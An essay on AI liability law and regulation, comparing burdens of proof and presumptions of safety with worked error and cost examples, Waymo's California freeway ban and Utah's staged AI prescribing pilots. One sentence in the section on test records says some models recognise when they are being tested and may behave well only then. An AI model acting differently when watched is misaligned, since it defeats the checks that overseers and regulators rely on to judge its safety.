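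Sacks's other charge is "regulatory capture", by which he means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that it can easily follow and its competitors can't. He repeated the charge against the November plan, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes their appeals. Amodei replied to the charge in August that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, such as by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

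Kahn sides with Amodei. Chains probably find San Francisco's restaurant regulations easier to follow than small owners do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants.

An exemption answers the charge for small companies. It helps less with a company about to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost of testing just as it became a serious competitor. Developers that publish their weights would also find it harder to make a safety case, since they can't monitor users or withdraw the model. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models, but a strict burden of proof could exclude the most capable ones.

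Commentators who disagree about regulation share Sacks's suspicion of the companies. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business has no need to capture these rules because it created them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check who sets the thresholds and who pays the testers, but it isn't evidence that the rule is bad.

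Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing told it too little about a new flight-control system. The aircraft kept flying after a crash in October 2018, and regulators around the world grounded it only after a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would probably depend even more on the companies, because they employ so many of the people who understand the models. Evaluators based inside the companies would get better information, but they might also come to share the companies' views.

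Sacks would instead leave safety to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, which also quotes him as saying that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". Developers would not have to prove anything before release. Lawsuits would matter more because they would be the main way to hold careless developers to account.

### Before release and after injury

Approval concerns everyone who might use a product, while an injury claim concerns one person, so a law can put the burden of proof on the developer at one stage and on someone else at the other. Mistakes also have different consequences, since a regulator that wrongly refuses a model deprives all its users of it, while a court that wrongly decides a claim costs one side money.

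| Law or proposal | Before release | After an injury |
|---|---|---|
| US premarket approval of devices | The manufacturer must prove reasonable safety | Federal law bars most claims |
| US drugs in most states | The manufacturer must prove safety | The patient must prove the claim |
| Hiller and Sewell | Nobody has to prove anything | The developer or vendor must explain the system |
| Amodei | The developer must submit to tests, and the government can block the model | No change proposed |

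The last two proposals could operate together, since they address largely different harms. Grace's interviewer could pass tests for all four of Amodei's risks and still mark down Nigerian accents. Hiller and Sewell's presumption would be of little use after a biological weapon attack, because the AI system wouldn't have made a decision about any of the victims.

A draft US Senate bill would deal with both stages. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators want to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. If it also overrode ordinary injury claims, people harmed by an AI system would depend on the new duty of care. They would need to know whether they could enforce it themselves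 and who had to prove a breach.

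## Which presumption suits risks that appear after deployment

Presumptions that protect a maker usually rest on something that happened before anyone was hurt, and few of them end if evidence of a danger emerges later. The table compares the main laws and proposals on five questions.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Presumed fact | Who must rebut | What rebuts it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
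| EU Product Liability Directive | Withheld evidence, a breached safety rule, an obvious malfunction, or a likely defect that is excessively hard to prove | Defect (with similar rules for causation) | Maker | Not specified | The question arises afresh in each claim |
| Michigan's drug law, 1996–2024 | FDA approval | No defect and no liability | Patient | Bribery or fraud on the FDA | For sales after an FDA order to withdraw the drug |
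| Texas's rule on drug warnings | FDA approval of the warnings | No liability | Patient | Five listed grounds | For sales after an FDA order to withdraw the drug |
| US premarket approval | FDA approval of the device | None formally, but most claims fail | Nobody can | Nothing, though a patient may prove a breach of federal rules | If the FDA withdraws approval |
| EU AI Act | Following a cited standard | Conformity with the requirements it covers | Market surveillance authority | Proof of a breach | When the provider departs from the standard or the citation ends |
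| English rule on computer evidence | A computer produced the record | The computer was working | Whoever disputes the record | Evidence that it may not have been | As soon as that evidence appears |
| Ohio HB 628 | A licensed body verified the system for the risk that caused the injury | No liability | Injured person | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury | For injuries after verification ends |
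| Colorado's 2024 AI law (repealed) | Compliance with the law's duties | Reasonable care | Attorney general | Not specified | When the developer stops complying |
| Hiller and Sewell's proposal | An advanced, opaque system made a consequential decision | Malfunction | Developer or vendor | An explanation of the decision | Not specified |

In injury claims, the rules that favour makers put the burden of rebuttal on the person with the least access to the evidence, and they tend to require the wrong evidence. Proof that the product was dangerous was not enough in Michigan and would not be enough in Ohio. Any sign of a fault is enough to rebut the English presumption, but the subpostmasters had no means of finding one.

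The AI Act is better suited to new dangers than the other rules that favour makers. It leaves rebuttal to an authority that can demand the provider's data and act against a system that complies with the Act but is still a risk. However, it doesn't compensate anyone. Under most of the other rules, a maker keeps its protection until an official or a certifier ends it, and an injured person can't force them to do so.

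### What a clean test record leaves open

At 95 per cent confidence, a model that passes 10,000 independent trials could still fail about 3 times in 10,000, which is 3,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses. (A model with that failure rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record.)

A rarer fault would probably go unnoticed. If the model fails once in 100,000 uses, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 trials, and after release it will fail about 100 times a day. The developer would need some 300,000 clean trials to rule out a fault that rare with the same confidence, and about 30 million, equal to three days of public use, to rule out more than one failure a day.

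Extra trials before release don't help if conditions change afterwards. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests could pass a million trials.

A clean record is a good reason to presume that a model has no common faults, but not that it has no rare ones. Ordinary use can produce more evidence within days of release than all earlier testing, if somebody checks the results, and a presumption fixed on the day of release ignores that evidence.

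### A hundred claims

Suppose 100 people sue AI developers, and a defect caused the injury in 40 cases. Developers hold most of the records, so claimants can prove the defect in only 10 of those 40 cases, while developers can disprove 48 of the 60 unfounded claims.

If claimants carry the burden of persuasion, 30 of the 40 with a genuine case lose. All 60 unfounded claims also fail, so the courts get 30 results wrong. If developers carry the burden, all 40 genuine claims succeed. Developers defeat 48 of the unfounded claims and wrongly pay for the other 12, so the courts get 12 results wrong. Under a conclusive presumption of safety, every genuine claim fails, so the courts get 40 results wrong.

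Suppose claimants can prove 90 per cent of real defects, perhaps because they have full access to the logs, but developers can disprove only half of unfounded claims because nobody can explain what the model did.

| Rule | Wrong results when claimants prove 25% and developers disprove 80% | Wrong results when claimants prove 90% and developers disprove 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant carries the burden | 30 | 4 |
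| Developer carries the burden | 12 | 30 |
| Conclusive presumption of safety | 40 | 40 |

The best rule therefore depends on what each side can prove, which differs between AI systems, and on the share of claims that are genuine. With the first set of figures, placing the burden on the developer produces fewer errors if more than about 21 per cent of claims are genuine. With the second set, the threshold is 83 per cent.

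In this example, a conclusive presumption can't produce fewer errors than a claimant's burden, whatever the figures, because it produces all the same errors and also blocks genuine claims that people could have proved. Its advantages are cheaper litigation and certainty for developers.

The example assumes that nobody proves something false, that no case settles, that the same 100 people sue under every rule and that all wrong results are equally bad. The assumption about who sues is doubtful. Hay and Spier (1997) point out in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay something to avoid the cost of meeting it, which can attract people with weak claims. In the first scenario, placing the burden on the developer would lose its advantage if the number of unfounded claims rose from 60 to 150.

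Giving all errors equal weight is also a choice. *Burden of Proof* explains that the strictness of a proof requirement determines how many errors wrongly impose liability and how many wrongly deny it. All 30 errors under the claimant's burden leave injured people without compensation, while all 12 under the developer's burden make companies pay for defects that didn't exist. If a legislature considered a wrongful payment two and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it would have no reason to prefer either rule.

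Hay and Spier compare costs rather than errors. In their model, only the party with the burden presents evidence, and only if the evidence helps it. For an alleged defect, their rule puts the burden on the claimant if the claimant's cost of proving the defect, multiplied by the probability that it exists, is lower than the developer's cost of disproving it, multiplied by the probability that it doesn't.

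Suppose an expert would charge the patient in the insulin case $60,000 to reconstruct what the model did, and the maker could do the same from its own logs for $10,000. If 40 of every 100 claims are genuine, the expected cost per claim is $24,000 when patients carry the burden and $6,000 when the maker does. On this reasoning, the maker should carry the burden whenever the patient's costs are more than one and a half times its own.

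The same model explains why claimants normally carry the burden. In Hay and Spier's example, people obey the law 90 per cent of the time and claimants' costs are 50 per cent higher than defendants'. The claimant should then carry the burden unless what the court already knows is at least six times as likely after a breach as after lawful conduct. A surgical instrument left inside a patient would easily meet that test, but a low score from an AI interviewer would not, so only the applicant's much higher costs could justify moving the burden in that case.

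### Who would take more care

In Hay and Spier's basic model, shifting the burden of proof doesn't change how careful people are, provided the legal standard of care is efficient. Both sides have the same decisive evidence, so the outcome depends only on whether the defendant was careful.

Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022), in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, show that this result no longer holds if some evidence never becomes available. When claimants have trouble proving their case, presuming that the injurer was negligent makes injurers more careful, and presuming that the injurer was not negligent makes them less careful.

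The 100 claims help to explain this. Suppose someone will be injured and sue whether or not the developer removes a defect. If claimants carry the burden and can prove a quarter of real defects, removing the defect cuts the developer's chance of having to pay from 25 per cent to zero. If the developer carries the burden, removing it cuts that chance from 100 per cent to 20 per cent, which is a much stronger incentive. With the second set of figures, the incentive is stronger under the claimant's burden, where removing the defect cuts the chance by 90 percentage points, compared with 50 under the developer's. Under a conclusive presumption, the developer gains nothing in court from removing the defect.

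Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2024) argue in *Presumption of Negligence* that the choice of presumption should take account of who will invest in recording evidence, and they introduce the idea of a "best discovery-bearer". For most AI systems this is probably the developer, because it controls what the system logs and therefore what evidence will exist.

Other economists reach results that favour defendants. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that the burden of proof affects incentives most when it falls on the party whose conduct is not in dispute. For an AI injury, that would be the injured person. But this seems unlikely to encourage care where the injured person has no evidence to present, as in three quarters of the genuine cases in the first scenario.

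*Preponderance of Evidence* finds that the ordinary civil standard, under which the more probable account wins, gives people the strongest incentive to take care, even if the two sides have unequal access to evidence. This counts against Ohio's bill, which would require clear and convincing evidence from the side with less access. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* adds that a rule can be good for incentives without producing the fewest wrong results, so a legislature shouldn't choose a burden of proof only by counting errors.

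Developers' best argument is that making them bear the burden of proof can also discourage useful products. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2011) describes the choice of burden as a trade-off between deterring harm and chilling beneficial activity. A company that expects to pay for some injuries it didn't cause may decide not to release a good medical app.

How serious this is depends partly on whether careful developers can defend themselves better than careless ones. Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000) include this difference among the factors that determine the best presumption. In their model, a strong presumption for defendants ends lawsuits but encourages defendants to take too little care, and a strong presumption for claimants has the opposite effects. If a developer that tested its app thoroughly can produce results that clear it, putting the burden on developers rewards testing. If even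 careful developers can't explain the AI model, the burden mainly discourages them from releasing it.

### Waymo's safe average and its freeway problem

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has unusually good safety figures. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.77 for human drivers under comparable conditions.

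These are Waymo's own figures, but companies must report such crashes to the federal road safety agency, and Waymo publishes a list that lets researchers trace each one. The comparison includes an estimate of the crashes by human drivers that nobody reports to the police. A moderate error in that estimate wouldn't eliminate a difference this large.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem came back. The DMV called the problem an imminent hazard to public safety. Despite the headline,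 the order covered only California, and Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the company's second freeway halt in the state that year.

Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company had also announced two recalls by the end of November, one before it had a fix.

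The good average is compatible with the freeway problem because Waymo's comparison with human crashes covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how well the cars drive on freeways. Even on surface streets, the results vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human level, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it.

Suppose a Waymo car drives into a closed lane and injures a road worker. The company could argue for a presumption that its cars have no defects, since they are much safer than human drivers. The cars' overall safety would be a fair reason to let them onto the road, but it wouldn't help a court decide whether this car had a fault in recognising closed lanes. The court could look at how often the cars handle closures correctly, which is much more relevant.

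The company could also argue that lawsuits will delay the replacement of human drivers and so lead to more deaths. This is a serious point, but a good safety record also lowers liability costs. A fleet with a fifth of the injury crashes should face roughly a fifth of the claims, so Waymo can better afford to carry the burden of proof than a company with a dangerous car. According to Guerra and colleagues' survey of European law, Germany has applied a mix of strict liability and presumed fault to motor accidents since 1909. Its car industry survived, though one industry's survival is weak evidence about the cost of such rules.

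California's order put the burden of proof on Waymo without finding that its cars are unsafe in general. The restriction covers only freeways and lasts until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo could continue giving rides on city streets, where its evidence of safety is strongest.

### Protection with an expiry date

A legislature may still want to give developers a strong presumption, for instance in return for outside testing. The simplest limit is an expiry date. The presumption could end after 12 months unless the developer supplied new evidence. After studying recalls of AI devices, Lee and colleagues suggested a similar rule for clearances.

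A presumption of safety that expires on a fixed date helps with planning, because everyone knows the date in advance. Its expiry also needn't make the developer liable. The ordinary rules return, and an injured person still has to prove the claim.

A presumption of safety that must be renewed at fixed intervals can miss dangers that arise between renewals, such as a faulty update released the day after one. A very short term would reduce this problem, but it would make small companies spend much of their time on renewals.

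The benefit also depends on what renewal requires. If the developer can submit the same tests again, expiry adds little but paperwork. Renewal should require evidence from actual use, but some products generate far more of it than others. A hospital that uses a program 200 times a day will use it 73,000 times in a year. If specialists checked every result and found no failure, they could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 24,000. People use a popular chatbot that many times in a few minutes, although nobody will check all the results. A fixed term may therefore be too short for some products and too long for others.

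### Losing protection after incidents or updates

Protection could instead end when something happens. This responds faster than an expiry date, but the law has to define the event.

A count of incidents would be a poor test for ending a system's protection. A system with ten million uses a day and one failure per million has about ten failures a day, so a limit of ten would end its protection on the first day. A far more dangerous system with few users might stay below the limit for years. It would be better to end the protection when a system exceeds a failure rate that the developer declared in advance, or when the same kind of failure returns after the company has tried to correct it, which is the pattern that led to California's order.

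Developers often learn about incidents first, and a rule like this gives them a reason to blame the user. Colorado's repealed law partly addressed this problem by taking the presumption away from a developer that hid discrimination it knew about.

Legislators also have to decide whether the presumption should apply when a person's injury first reveals the danger. Under the Ohio bill, that person would still face the presumption, and only later victims would escape it. It would be fairer to lift it for the first incident too. The developer would have less certainty, but it could still defend the claim on the evidence.

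If every update ended the presumption of safety, a developer might postpone a security patch to keep it, but if no update did, the developer could replace the whole model and stay protected. A compromise, suggested by the FDA's change control plans, is to continue protection if the new version passed tests agreed in advance and the developer can produce the results. Developers should find this fairly predictable because they control their updates. A rule that depends on accidents will always leave them some uncertainty, because they have less control over accidents.

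### Protection in return for disclosure

A presumption of safety could apply only if the developer hands over specified records, such as its test results, version history, reports of similar incidents and the log of the disputed event. Conversely, the EU directive presumes that a product is defective if its maker withholds relevant evidence.

Disclosure can prevent more errors than shifting the burden to developers. In the 100 claims, shifting the burden cuts errors from 30 to 12. If claimants kept the burden but disclosure let them prove 90 per cent of real defects, there would be 4 errors, and no developer would pay for a defect that didn't exist.

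The law would have to name the records. Hay and Spier observe that a claimant who doesn't know which files matter may demand all of them and search through them at great expense. A developer could add to that expense by delivering millions of lines of logs. The condition should also cover records that the developer ought to have kept, because otherwise a developer could keep its protection by recording nothing.

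Disclosing these documents could reveal a developer's trade secrets and give claimants evidence to use against it. Courts can restrict who sees the secrets, but preventing claimants from using the documents would defeat the purpose of disclosure. In return, developers would know whether they were protected, because protection would depend on their own record-keeping and not on an authority's timetable or the number of accidents.

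This is the best basis for a presumption that favours developers, and the other limits can be added to it. It is least useful when the records don't explain the failure. For example, a complete log might show that the app recommended a fourfold dose but not why. The patient would then need something like the EU's rule for complex cases, or a rule requiring the developer to show that the app was sound.

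### Trust in stages in Utah

Utah lets companies gradually earn freedom from supervision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with a licensing authority to let a company use AI despite a state rule that would impede that use. Companies are testing AI systems that renew prescriptions, and in autumn 2026 Nolla Health began piloting an AI system that issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

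ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages of Nolla's pilot. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne, and ends on 5 October 2027.

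The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different and stricter schedule for such pilots. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have made it stop. Even in the last stage, physicians check at least 10 per cent of cases every month. A company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance, however long its pilot has run.

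Utah relaxes physician review in stages, but a company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The company must also report regularly. Its initial agreement lasts at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of the same length.

The state has refined these rules over time. Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions, could originally advance after 250 renewals in total. It now needs 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record in one group no longer lets it advance in another. Ohio's bill similarly limits its presumption to the risk that the verifier examined.

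The stages are still too small to reveal rare errors. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports the thresholds for another company, Legion. A clinician reviews the system's first 250 cases and must agree with it in more than 98 per cent of them, which allows four disagreements. The next 1,000 cases require 99 per cent agreement. A dangerous error that occurs once in 500 renewals has about a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 250 cases and an 8 per cent chance of not appearing in all 1,250. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a physician and a program can make the same mistake.

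Some doctors think Utah moved too fast with Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about it in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the board wanted the pilot suspended immediately. The state kept it going, and the board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

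The stages give developers a clear path, since they know which figures they must reach. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, said the programme gives companies "the certainty necessary" to develop their products (in Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*). That overstates the certainty, because the state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Utah also can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether Nolla's system needed the FDA's permission as a medical device.

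Utah gives the companies no protection against injury claims. Patients keep all their usual remedies, and each company must have insurance or set aside its own money for harm caused by the AI. The pilots are therefore a model for relaxing supervision but not for shifting a burden in court.

A legislature could extend the idea to injury claims. During the early stages, the developer might have to convince the court that its system was not defective. Once the system had a good record in a particular use, the claimant would again have to prove a defect, with full access to the records. This would give developers a reason to gather evidence from real use. But the law would have to require checks on a random sample of cases, since a company that looked for errors less carefully would otherwise appear to have a better record.

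### Harm that nobody can undo

All four designs rely on learning from mistakes. This works for an app that gives a few patients a rash, because doctors can notice the problem, treat the patients and stop using the app, but it fails if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe.

Utah's AI policy office is less willing to test a system if a wrong answer would cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, and it demands more evidence as the risk rises. Its prescribing pilots have so far excluded controlled substances, emergency care and patients in unstable condition.

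The same reasoning supports requiring the developer to prove safety before release, to a much higher standard than civil courts use. If releasing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a safe one, release is worthwhile only when the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 2 per cent. A regulator that approved every model that was more likely than not to be safe would accept far too much risk. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the ratio could be much higher than 50, and 10,000 trials without a failure would be far too few to justify release.

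Such a standard gives developers little certainty, because they may spend a great deal on a model and never get permission to release it. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the thresholds early and assessing a model during development, though they couldn't promise approval.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. By Waymo's estimate, its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. If California had kept the cars off the road until Waymo could prove their safety to a near certainty, some of those crashes would have happened. Requiring such proof whenever a product might kill someone would block many products that save lives.

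The strict standard should therefore apply where a single failure could injure very many people, or where nobody could stop the harm after discovering it. Nobody can recall published model weights the way a regulator can order a fleet of cars off the freeway, so any proof of safety has to come before publication.
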